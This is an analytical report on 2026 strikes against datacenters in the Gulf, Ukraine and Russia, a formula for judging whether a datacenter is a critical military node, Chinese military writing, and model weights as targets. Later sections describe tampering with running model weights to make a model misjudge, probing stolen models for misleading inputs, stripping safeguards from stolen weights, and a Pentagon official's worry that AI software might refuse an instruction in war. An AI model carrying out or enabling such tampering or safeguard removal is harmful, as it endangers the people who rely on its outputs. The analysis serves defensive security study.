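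The lists are so broad that they look like threats against American business. A planner trying to paralyse American forces would leave out Apple and would have no reason to warn the other companies. Oracle was also on one of the lists, and an Oracle site in Dubai was damaged later in the war. Oracle shares the Pentagon's main cloud contract with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Iran could describe any of the four as a military supplier.

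The ceasefire collapsed in July. On the 21st, after ten nights in a row of American strikes, the IRGC announced that it had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026) could not verify the claim in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, but CNN later reported satellite images showing extensive damage. This time Iran clearly meant to hit Amazon in Bahrain.

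Iran gave two reasons for attacking Amazon's data center in Bahrain. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes the IRGC as saying it was retaliating for American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. In a Telegram post cited by CNN, Iran said it attacked because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. This was the closest Iran came to arguing that it was disabling part of the American war effort. But Amazon's Bahrain region had been having problems since March, and Amazon had spent months urging customers to move. Any important military work had probably left long before the missiles arrived, so retaliation is the more convincing motive.

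### What Amazon could not recover

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more datacenters with their own power and network connections, so customers can keep their services running if one zone fails by spreading them over several. Amazon has three zones in the UAE.

On 15 September 2026 Amazon told customers that it could not restore data stored only in one of those three zones, or only in the Bahrain region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what Amazon's services could withstand. Amazon's statement covered the whole Bahrain region, which news reports often understate as a loss of data at two sites.

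Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, attributes the losses to the March strikes, though some of the losses in Bahrain may date from July. CNN dates the first attack there to 30 April, which can't be right, since Amazon had reported the damage by 2 March.

Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that they could still copy. The same attack led to a short restoration time, a very long one or a permanent loss, depending on what the customer had arranged beforehand. A bank with a recent backup in Europe needed only to load the backup and redirect its users, while a customer who kept everything in the wrong zone lost it for good. At the damaged buildings, Amazon was still replacing equipment more than six months after the first strikes and promised only an update "in the coming months".

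The strikes seem to have hurt the Gulf's plans to become a centre of AI more than they hurt any country's armed forces. CNN reported in August that insurance for datacenters was becoming much more expensive and that some insurers would not cover certain risks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Stargate campus in the UAE, originally planned to cover ten square miles, was reportedly under review by September. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE was also considering building datacenters underground. If Iran wanted to make American investment in the Gulf look risky, it partly succeeded, but the Gulf states still had money and cheap energy, and none had given up on AI.

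Iran kept up the threat after the fighting paused. In October its security chief warned that datacenters and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the war resumed.

### Russia and Ukraine in autumn 2026

Russia and Ukraine had been destroying each other's infrastructure for years before either side began a campaign against datacenters. On 11 September 2026, Russia struck the Be-Mobile datacenter in Kyiv as part of a larger attack. The Russian military said the site stored, processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukrainian forces and supported military networks. Ukraine said it was civilian. According to the Russian news agency TASS, this was the first time an official Russian military report had named a datacenter as a target.

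Later that month Russian attacks damaged at least six more Ukrainian datacenters, along with equipment belonging to the telecommunications companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports that one strike, on 23 September, cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

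Russia said the datacenters it hit handled battlefield intelligence, which would make the strikes an attempt to paralyze Ukraine's operational system. The claim is plausible, since Ukraine's Delta battlefield software runs on cloud servers. But Russia published no proof that these buildings handled such intelligence, and the known effects were on households, internet providers and television. Russia had also bombed the power grid for four winters to weaken morale, and strikes on internet providers fit that campaign equally well.

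Ukraine replied in October with five strikes in eleven days.

| Date | Place | Owner | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire and complete shutdown; held two of the company's three supercomputers |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Partial damage to the company's largest datacenter |
| 10–11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete shutdown; held the third supercomputer |
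| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Datacenter and AI hub, still under construction |
| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte | Served Russia's largest social network |

President Zelensky described the Yandex strikes as retaliation, saying, "We always respond in kind." The timing and choice of targets support this. Ukraine had previously attacked oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses, and began striking datacenters within weeks of Russia doing so.

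Yandex runs search, maps, taxis, deliveries, payments and a voice assistant, and its cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026. People across Russia had trouble with all of these services, and more than a dozen outside companies lost service, including the Russian part of TikTok. Some commercial courts had to postpone hearings, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). None of these reports describes a Russian headquarters or air defence unit that stopped working, but the Russian military would be unlikely to announce it if one had.

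Yandex had practised for the loss of one of its six datacenters, but Ukraine disabled or damaged three within four days. The company told cloud customers not to rely solely on switching between parts of its own cloud, and arranged for three competitors to take them in. One was VK Cloud, which has the same owner as VKontakte, whose St Petersburg datacenter Ukraine hit a week later. Yandex also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for drone strikes. It said it was "very difficult" to give a timetable for restoring the equipment, and most outside experts expected repairs to take months or years.

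### How long the damage lasts

This is partly because fire does more harm than the explosion. In the Gulf, Amazon reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from putting out the fires. Smoke also spreads soot, which conducts electricity and corrodes metal, so servers that never burned may still need cleaning or replacing.

Yandex has to replace any damaged chips, but its supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, American chips that export controls prevent Russia from buying legally. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) draws on interviews by the Russian science publication T-invariant with four computing specialists, who believe the strikes seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. Cleaning could take months and replacing chips could take years. By this account, all three supercomputers were out of service indefinitely,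 and Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November.

These are informed guesses from outside. Antoniuk noted after the third strike that Yandex had not disclosed whether the strikes damaged the supercomputers. Even an undamaged supercomputer is out of service if its building has no power. The comparison with Kazakhstan probably refers to rankings of known supercomputers, which publishers update each November. A country could drop several places in those rankings without losing much of its ability to use AI.

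Russia also had less AI computing power to lose than the headlines suggested. When Yandex unveiled the three supercomputers in 2021, they had about 3,800 A100s in total. An A100 has roughly a third of the computing power of an H100, so together they matched about 1,200 H100s, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2's computing power. They would need about 3 MW, while the three datacenters together had about 115 MW. Yandex may have added AI chips since, but most of what Ukraine hit was evidently ordinary cloud computing.

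Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Russian activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia far behind in the AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations expects them to have a minimal effect on the global race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Both assessments can be right, since losing a few thousand old chips can be a serious setback for a country that can't replace them and still have little effect on other countries.

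### Ukraine's data abroad and Russia's at home

Ukraine kept copies of critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the harm from Russian strikes. Russia's policy of digital sovereignty requires companies to store data inside the country, and Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that this made Russia's infrastructure easier to take down. Among Amazon's customers in the Gulf, only those with data in another region recovered, which is some evidence that keeping data in more than one place limits the harm from attacks.

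The comparison between Russia and Ukraine is still loose, because location was far from the only difference. Ukraine hit half the datacenters of a single company that a large part of the Russian economy relied on, while Russia's September strikes were spread over at least half a dozen smaller operators. Ukrainians had also had more than four years of bombardment in which to prepare. Ukrainian companies can buy replacement servers from the West, and Russian ones mostly can't.

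The losses also differed in kind. Storing a copy of the land register in Poland protects the register, but it doesn't reconnect a household in Kyiv whose internet provider has lost its equipment. In Russia, much of the loss was computing capacity. Yandex could have kept a copy of every file abroad and still lacked machines to run its services, and few Western cloud companies would have rented it any, regardless of what Russian law allowed. Storing data abroad therefore looks like a good way to avoid permanent loss, but it shortens an outage only if spare computing capacity is also available.

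### What the attackers did not hit

None of these strikes hit a datacenter known to train or run the most capable AI models for their developers. The Amazon sites in the Gulf were general cloud datacenters, Yandex was years behind the leading AI companies, and Stargate UAE has only been threatened so far. No developer has yet had to restart a frontier training run, or choose which users of a leading model to cut off, because of an attack.

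No attack reached a datacenter in the United States or mainland China either. Iran struck American companies' datacenters in small neighbouring countries within easy reach of its drones. Ukraine hit datacenters in Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine was already striking many other kinds of buildings there. A Chinese strike on a datacenter in Indiana, or an American strike on one in Inner Mongolia, would be a far greater escalation, and these cases offer almost no guidance on how either government would respond.

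The cases also provide little evidence about military dependence on AI. The governments and companies involved had good reasons to hide any disruption to military work, so the public record consists mostly of civilian outages. Only Bank Sepah had a publicly known military function, which was payroll.

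## When an AI datacenter counts as a critical node

A datacenter is a critical node only if it performs a function that the rest of the system needs and cannot quickly replace. The attacks of 2026 showed that states will strike datacenters, but being struck does not make a datacenter critical. It is not critical if it performs only a small share of the function, if forces can manage without the function until the war ends, or if the owner can move the work elsewhere before anyone at the front notices.

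A target's price is a poor indicator of whether it is a critical node. In 1991 the Iraqi army in Kuwait depended on telephone exchanges that cost a tiny fraction of what a large AI campus costs.

A visible datacenter is easier for an attacker to find, but that doesn't make it worth attacking. Satellite images show outsiders roughly how large a campus is, but not whose work runs inside. A datacenter's symbolic value matters mainly to an attacker who wants to punish or frighten. Iran, for example, threatened the Stargate campus in the UAE when most of it was still only planned and it could have done little or nothing for American forces.

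### A measure of criticality

Suppose an attacker disables a site on the first day of a war. The share of the function that the owner loses, averaged over the whole war, is roughly

loss = max(0, s − r) × min(R, max(0, T − L)) / T

where

- s is the site's share of the function
- r is the spare capacity at other sites, as a share of the whole function
- R is the restoration time in days
- T is the length of the war in days
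- L is the number of days before the site's work reaches the field

The term max(0, s − r) is the gap that remains after other sites take over what they can. The rest of the formula is the fraction of the war during which that gap affects forces. Work the site finished before the attack keeps reaching the field for L days, after which the gap lasts until the owner restores the site or the war ends.

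Suppose a site performs 30% of a side's inference, and other sites have spare capacity equal to 20% of the total. All numbers in this example are illustrative. Repairs take 180 days, which is plausible because Amazon was still replacing equipment in the Gulf after six months. Inference is useful immediately, so L is zero. The loss is 0.1 × 30/30, or 10%, in a 30-day war and 0.1 × 180/720, or 2.5%, in a 720-day war.

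A second example is a training site with the same share and repair time, but with no spare capacity elsewhere and a delay of 120 days before a new model reaches the forces. In a 30-day war the loss is zero, because the war ends three months before anyone would have used the model. In a 720-day war the loss is 0.3 × 180/720, or 7.5%, which is three times the loss from the inference site and makes the training site the better target.

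With these numbers, the loss from the training site peaks at 18% in a war of 300 days, which is just long enough for forces to feel the whole 180-day gap. The PLA drew its theory from the 1991 Gulf War, which lasted about six weeks, and the Kosovo campaign, which lasted 78 days. The loss would have been zero in either war. The war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years.

A planner does not know how long a war will last, but can often wait to find out. Destroying a training site on day 60 of a two-year war does nearly as much harm as destroying it on day 1, so a planner with a limited stock of long-range missiles has good reason to fire them at command posts and airfields first. Waiting is riskier when an attack relies on hidden access to a network, because the defender may find that access and shut it off.

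The formula weights every day of a war equally, which favours the defender. If other sites need two days to take over the inference work, the average loss over a 30-day war rises only from 10% to about 11%. But the side loses the full 30% during those two days, and an attacker could time the strike so that its landing fleet crosses a strait then.

The formula also covers only one site at a time, so it doesn't account for spare capacity running out when several sites are lost. Suppose two inference sites each carry 30% of the load, and the remaining sites can take over 20%. Losing one site leaves a gap of 10%, but losing both leaves a gap of 40%. Yandex ran into this problem when Ukraine hit three of its datacenters in four days. An attacker who can hit several sites together therefore gains more per site than an attacker who can hit only one.

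### Four hard cases

The choice of function matters more than any of the numbers, because a site with a negligible share of a country's computing power can handle most of one headquarters' work. The table applies the formula to four kinds of site, again with illustrative numbers. Its percentages refer to different functions, so a higher percentage does not by itself make a site the better target.

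| Site | Function | s | r | R (days) | L (days) | Loss, 30-day war | Loss, 720-day war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | Producing better models | 0.3 | 0 | 180 | 120 | 0% | 7.5% |
| One campus of a commercial inference fleet | Running models for all customers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 180 | 0 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Cloud region with military workloads | Processing one command's intelligence | 0.6 | 0.2 | 30 | 0 | 40% | 1.7% |
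| Small site near the front | AI support for one brigade | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 5% | 0.2% |

The numbers assumed for the training campus favor the attacker. No known campus has 30% of a country's AI computing power, and even Colossus 2 has perhaps 12% of the American total. The assumption of zero spare capacity is also doubtful, because most companies could move chips from inference to training if a government told them the next model mattered more than their customers. A company that saves copies of an unfinished model at another site would lose the machines in an attack but only a little of the training progress.

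Armies also use training to adapt existing models, for example to teach a drone to recognise a new kind of vehicle, and this can take days instead of months. If L falls from 120 days to 20, the loss in the 30-day war rises from zero to 10%, the same as for the inference site. But adapting a small model needs far fewer chips than training a frontier one, so many other sites could do it, and attacking a thousand-megawatt campus would be a poor way to stop it.

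The owner of a commercial inference fleet can protect military users by choosing who loses service, which the formula doesn't account for. If military users need 2% of the fleet's capacity and an attack removes 10%, the owner can cut off other customers and maintain full service for the military. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government demand priority for its orders. An attack on one campus would then mostly inconvenience programmers and office workers. Some of them design weapons or run factories, so the attack would still do some harm in a long war, but it would be closer to bombing an enemy's economy than to paralysing its forces.

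A cloud region that runs military work is the strongest candidate of the four, at least in a short war. Security rules may prevent classified work from moving to an ordinary datacenter, even one with thousands of idle chips, so r can be low for the military while it is high for everyone else. Amazon's commercial customers in the Gulf could restore a backup in Europe, but an intelligence unit might need a site with the right clearance, connections and staff. The 30 days in the table are the time needed to arrange such a site, not to repair the building.

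Attackers have to guess s because it is secret, as it probably was when Iran struck Amazon in March. An attacker who guesses wrong may waste missiles on a datacenter that stores, for example, a bank's backups. Defenders can make s harder to guess by spreading military work over several regions, which also raises r.

The small site near the front might be a few servers in a vehicle or a bunker. One server with eight AI chips draws about ten kilowatts, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what a large campus draws, and can run a capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The site may be its brigade's only source of AI support when the link to the rear fails. Its loss matters little over a whole war, because a replacement arrives in three days, but the same numbers give a loss of 50% over a three-day battle. A commander would attack such a site as part of a particular battle,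 much as armies have long attacked field headquarters.

### Chinese writing on attacking computing power

Chinese military writers identified computing power as a target before today's AI campuses existed. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a 2021 study by the American research organisation CNA, examined 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020. The writers treated data, algorithms and computing power as the foundations of intelligent warfare. The study predicted operations to deny or degrade all three, and noted that military AI also depends on electricity, networks and command centres. The articles did not represent official policy, and most of the writers expected humans to remain decisive. They wrote before ChatGPT, so they were probably not thinking of commercial campuses that serve hundreds of millions of people.

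*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles are mostly about logistics and speeding up the PLA's own strikes. The vulnerabilities they discuss are mostly the PLA's own, including scarce data, poorly trained officers, hidden backdoors in software, and an enemy feeding its systems fake signals and maps.

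In 2025, Kang and Li, two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University, warned that adversaries might attack computing centres or power plants. Their concern was about defence, so it doesn't show that the PLA plans to attack such facilities in other countries. Wang and colleagues also warn that academic journals may not reflect what the PLA does in practice.

Military authors writing in *PLA Daily* in 2026 also gave computing and infrastructure a larger role in war. One article, summarised in Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*, lists data, algorithms, networks and intelligence as decisive combat factors, but not computing power. A September 2026 article on "new infrastructure" argues that the main source of combat power is gradually shifting towards infrastructure as war becomes more intelligent. That shift is a reason to build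 more infrastructure and, by implication, a reason for an enemy to attack it.

The most detailed recent argument about nodes is a July 2026 column by He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong. They argue that an attack on a command node should aim to end its ability to make decisions rather than to destroy the building. Modern command nodes are scattered and move often, so large explosions are an inefficient way to attack them. They recommend precise attacks on the parts that move information, produce decisions and send out orders, in the hope that the failure spreads to the rest of the system.

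The column is about command posts and does not discuss datacenters. Its reasoning would support attacking a datacenter that produces an enemy's decisions, but not one that is merely large. It also favours methods that disable a function without destroying the whole campus. General Mattis's objection to effects-based operations could be raised against the hope that failure will spread.

Chinese media commentators go much further than the officers. In August 2026 the portal China.com republished a blog post on datacenters as missile targets, under a headline attributing it to an expert. According to the post, Iran's strikes on Amazon in Bahrain cut the American military's AI command chain in the Middle East, reduced the efficiency of its intelligence analysis by 90%, blinded its drone swarms and forced it to shelve several raids. The writer cites unspecified media reports and offers no evidence.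 A collapse of that size is hard to reconcile with the American air campaign, which continued during the July attacks. The post shows that some Chinese readers are now told that datacenters are the enemy's vital point, but it is not evidence of what the PLA has concluded.

No military text in this literature names a frontier training campus or a commercial inference fleet as a target. This is only weak evidence that the PLA doesn't plan to attack them, because it would be unlikely to publish a list of American datacenters if it had one. Still, PLA authors write openly about attacking command posts, satellites and aircraft carriers.

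### Redundancy

The best reason to doubt that AI datacenters are critical nodes is that computing is easier to move than most wartime production, such as steelmaking. China's eight national computing hubs can exchange data with a delay of no more than about 20 milliseconds, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网), so for most purposes it makes no difference to a user which hub does the work.

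China's computing power is also spread out. Huanqiu reports that China had 1.88 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of March 2026, where one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. If the figure is for half-precision arithmetic, as Chinese figures for AI computing usually are, it equals roughly 1.9 million H100 chips, not much more than Colossus 2 alone. Huawei's Horinger campus would have around 5% of the national total. An attacker would have to disable many sites to cut China's AI computing by a third.

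Zhou, Li and Shao (2026), reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, write that a national platform for monitoring and allocating computing work already connects about 70% of this capacity. An executive at the company that runs a hub in Zhengzhou told them that pooling work between centres has raised the use of the network's machines from under 50% to full load. The company has an interest in exaggerating this figure, but if it is even roughly true, the network that lets China move work between sites also leaves less spare capacity to receive it. Moving military jobs would then require displacing other users' jobs.

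The PLA is preparing its own networks for losses. In an exercise described in an October 2026 *PLA Daily* report, simulated enemy fire cut a link in the Karakoram mountains. An engineer at a distant control centre planned a detour and had three stations switch at the same time, and the troops' training continued unaffected. In an earlier exercise, a link was down for more than 20 minutes before anyone noticed, and the umpires ruled that the unit had lost. The newspaper includes this failure to make the reform look good, but it also shows that restoration time includes the time it takes to notice a break.

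Another unit has been building a cloud for the whole PLA that is "physically distributed, logically unified", meaning that machines in many places work as a single system. According to a June 2026 *PLA Daily* report, some units resisted because they feared that new connections would break their software, and others because they regarded their data as their own. A team took three months to connect one reluctant user. Spare machines therefore don't count towards r until units have agreed to share them and tested the connections.

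Russian drones and artillery destroyed a series of Ukrainian Starlink terminals, but Ukrainian units kept their command links open through a ground network, according to a November 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary that cites media reports. Computing power is harder to replace than a communications link, because a message can take any surviving route, while a model needs a machine with enough suitable chips.

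### Distance, and whether the function matters

The formula describes the loss if an attack succeeds, and distance makes success less likely. The largest American campuses are thousands of miles from Taiwan and deep inside a nuclear-armed state. But forces in the Pacific can use a model in Indiana only while cables, satellites and radios carry its answers. To cut those forces off from AI, an attacker could target the links nearest the front, which would be less provocative than striking a datacenter and would also disrupt everything else the links carry. This fits the PLA's own order of targets, which puts the flow of information first. A datacenter that carries most of a function can therefore still be a poor target if attacking something easier would stop the same function.

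The opposing view is that AI has already become too important to lose. According to Ma (2026) in *Fortune China*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who heads the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, argues that almost all American military operations depend on storing, moving and processing large amounts of data quickly. Ma also reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, worried that the AI software might go down or refuse an instruction during the next war and endanger soldiers.

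Michael's worry is better evidence than Deptula's argument because Michael was describing dependence on a particular AI product. Deptula was arguing for building datacenters despite public opposition, and "data" covers everything from radar tracks to payroll, most of which needs no frontier model. Still, Michael was worried about what an outage might do, not describing the effects of a real one, and an outage that puts soldiers at risk would not necessarily stop a campaign. Many military uses of AI, such as drafting reports, forecasting demand for spare parts and summarising documents, could stop for a month without changing who controls an island.

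Finding and choosing targets is the use of AI most likely to matter in the first weeks of a war. Ma credits an AI platform made by Palantir with helping the United States and Israel strike thousands of Iranian targets within days. Without it, staff would have produced the target lists more slowly, as they did in 1991. A force that lost AI would have to return to this older, slower way of fighting, and how much that harmed it would depend on whether the enemy had to slow down too. Two Chinese analysts quoted by Wang and colleagues are cautious about the benefit of AI, which they expect to "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it.

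r includes people who can do the work by hand. If a headquarters has enough trained staff to select half as many targets as its software does, it keeps half of that function after losing the datacenter, even if no other machine is available. This manual capacity shrinks when a military cuts the staff or stops practising without the software, so a site can become a critical node even if its size, its chips and the number of other datacenters stay the same.

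## Model weights as a target: theft, tampering and destruction

Model weights are an unusual kind of node because they are information and easy to copy. A destroyed radar has to be repaired or replaced, but the owner of a destroyed weights file may be able to reload it the same day. The harm from an attack depends mostly on whether the attacker destroys, steals or alters the weights.

### What each attack achieves

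Destroying one copy of a model's weights achieves little if the owner has another copy and enough chips to run it. RAND (2024) estimates that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which a few hard drives can hold. A company that serves a model to the public also has copies on servers in every datacenter that runs it. A missile strike on one of those datacenters would do its damage by destroying the chips, which are much harder to replace than the weights.

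In the PLA's terms, a server that holds model weights is part of the operational architecture, the physical network behind a force's capabilities. Destroying the server would remove an essential factor (a capability the force cannot do without) only if it held the last copy of the weights.

Stealing model weights gives the thief a capability but leaves the owner's intact. It therefore does not directly attack any of the PLA's four kinds of target, though it strengthens the thief's own operational system. It can also help prepare a later attack, because the thief can run the model privately for as long as they like, looking for inputs that make it misjudge, without the owner knowing. This is useful reconnaissance if an enemy headquarters uses the same model to choose targets.

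Of the three attacks, tampering fits system destruction warfare best. According to a 2012 PLA textbook quoted in Engstrom's RAND study, a system can become useless if its essential elements "fail or make mistakes". A model altered to overlook one type of missile launcher keeps running but makes mistakes. Tampering can also slow the enemy's operations after it is discovered, because staff who no longer trust the model have to check its answers by hand.

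The evidence that tampering works comes mainly from laboratories. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) altered a running model's weights so that it gave wrong answers, and showed that security tools designed for ordinary processors miss this kind of attack. Their company, Stealthium, sells a product that detects it, so they have a reason to stress the danger. They controlled the machine they tested, while a real attacker would first have to break into one. Once the owner notices the tampering, removing the intruder and reloading a clean copy is quick, so almost all of the restoration time is the time it takes to notice.

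Stealing model weights suits peacetime better than war, because the thief needs time to benefit from them and may go undetected the whole time. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that the United States has not declared how it would respond to the theft of weights or the sabotage of AI infrastructure. They think adversaries may reasonably regard the risk as acceptable. Bombing a site that holds weights makes sense only in war, when the attacker no longer needs to hide.

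An attacker who tampers with model weights needs to get in during peacetime for an effect that matters in war, and by then the owner may have replaced the model, altered weights included. AI companies now release new models every few months. A military that keeps one approved model for years is more exposed. An attacker could instead interfere with the data or software used for training, in the hope of affecting later models too, but would have much less control over the result.

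### What a stolen model is worth

A thief needs chips to run stolen weights, though not many for limited use. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so two terabytes of weights fit on 25 of them, or four ordinary AI servers. These would draw around 40 kilowatts, which any office building can supply. Four servers are enough for an intelligence agency that wants help with hacking or analysis. Even Yandex's three supercomputers, with about 3,800 older chips, could have run dozens of copies. Serving a whole army or economy takes many thousands of chips, so a country without them can't make full use of stolen weights.

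According to RAND, the only other thing the thief needs is the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. This is harder to protect than the weights because many employees know it, and one of them could carry it out in their head. The thief might also be able to work it out from the weights.

RAND probably understates how hard it is to use stolen weights. Companies tune their models to particular hardware, and Google runs its own on chips that it doesn't sell in the ordinary way. A thief with Huawei or Nvidia chips would need engineers to rewrite the software that runs the model, and would also need software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks. The thief wouldn't get the data and expertise that the owner will use to build the next model.

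A stolen model loses value quickly because others soon publish one that is nearly as good. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of about four months. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap is shrinking.

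The thief's lead over what anyone can download lasts roughly

lead = max(0, g + u − d)

where

- g is the number of days between a model's release and an open-weight equivalent
- u is the number of days before release that the thief takes the weights (negative if the theft comes after release)
- d is the number of days the thief needs to get the model running

If g is 93 days and we assume d is 30, a thief who takes the weights on release day has a lead of 63 days. The lead falls to three days if the theft happens two months after release, and grows to about eight months if it happens six months before. Companies usually finish and test models well before releasing them, and may never release some, so unreleased models are the more valuable targets.

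For models already on sale, the evidence suggests that theft could erase months of a developer's lead, rather than the "potentially years of technological advantage" that Gekker and colleagues describe. A loss of years would be plausible only if the thief took an unreleased model much better than anything public, or if the gap between public models widened. General test scores may also hide a bigger gap in a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software.

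The formula leaves out a stolen model's value as intelligence about an enemy, which lasts as long as the enemy uses the model, even if a better one is free to download. A thief can also remove a model's safeguards, which Gekker and colleagues say takes relatively few additional training examples. But anyone can do the same to an open-weight model, so removing safeguards is also most useful when the stolen model is well ahead of the public ones.

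### Proved cases

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The report mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. A theft of weights might well stay secret, since the thief has no reason to announce it and the owner may not know.

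RAND nevertheless counts at least one leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked it. The two accounts are compatible if theft means breaking in, since people who had been given the files apparently leaked both. The files spread too widely to be withdrawn. Meta published the next version of LLaMA itself in July 2023, so it evidently found the damage tolerable.

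As far as is publicly known, the clearest case of insider theft did not involve model weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The stolen files described the chips and software of Google's AI datacenters. A federal jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. This kind of knowledge helps a rival build many models, so it may stay useful longer than any one model's weights.

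In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It later sued the intern for eight million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance denied rumours of far larger losses and said its commercial models were unaffected. Proposals for deterring a rival's AI projects rely on states being able to carry out similar sabotage covertly and on a larger scale.

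### Accusations of copying through public access

Most of the recent accusations concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The developer needs only an account and has no access to the original's weights, so the new model imitates some of the original's abilities but is not the same model.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made a similar accusation in April, and the State Department then told American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.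 TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe the practice as the core of these companies' strategy.

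Some of the details can't be right. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. One of the models that Moonshot AI supposedly copied is GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The lists look careless, but that doesn't refute the main accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already made in some detail. However, both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and none of this is as well established as Ding's conviction.

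The agencies say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model at the top of Raschka's ranking. If they are right, copying may partly explain why open-weight models are only three months behind. A state whose companies can get most of a model's abilities this way has less reason to steal the weights. Better defences against copying could therefore make theft more attractive, because stolen weights would close a wider gap.

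### Secrecy against backup

Destroying weights could matter if the owner keeps them in only one or two places for fear of theft. Owners are most likely to do this with unreleased models, which are the most valuable to steal and don't have to run in datacenters around the world.

Following security advice means keeping fewer copies. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of closely watched systems, even for owners aiming for a fairly low level of protection, because a thief needs only one badly protected copy. For defence against the most capable states, it recommends encryption keys that nobody can recover by another route, and putting security well ahead of availability. An owner who loses such a key loses the model, even if the encrypted file survives. RAND's study did not cover the risk of losing a model, so it did not weigh that risk against the risk of theft.

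To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose each site holding a copy has a 2% chance of theft and a 20% chance of destruction in a war, independently of the other sites.

| Sites holding a copy | Chance of theft | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.8% |

A second site cuts the chance of total loss by 16 percentage points and adds about two points to the chance of theft, so it is worth having unless the owner considers theft more than eight times as bad as loss. A third site is worth having only if theft is less than about 1.7 times as bad as loss. In practice the sites aren't independent, because a flaw in shared software or one disloyal employee could expose all of them at once. With the same 2% risk per site, a second copy would therefore add less than two points to the chance of theft. Extra copies would also protect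 less against loss than the table shows, because an attacker who knows where the sites are could strike them together.

An owner can recover from losing a model but can't take back stolen weights. The harm from a loss depends on what the owner can fall back on. A company that lost its newest model would still have the previous one, and could train a replacement in weeks or months if it still had the data and the chips. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models cost more. A military that had built its procedures around the lost model would also have to test the replacement.

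RAND's advice for defending against most state hackers allows a compromise in which several protected sites each hold a copy of the weights. Each site needs its own guards, isolated hardware and trusted staff. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about staff, and some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights. That limit would make it hard to run several sites around the clock.

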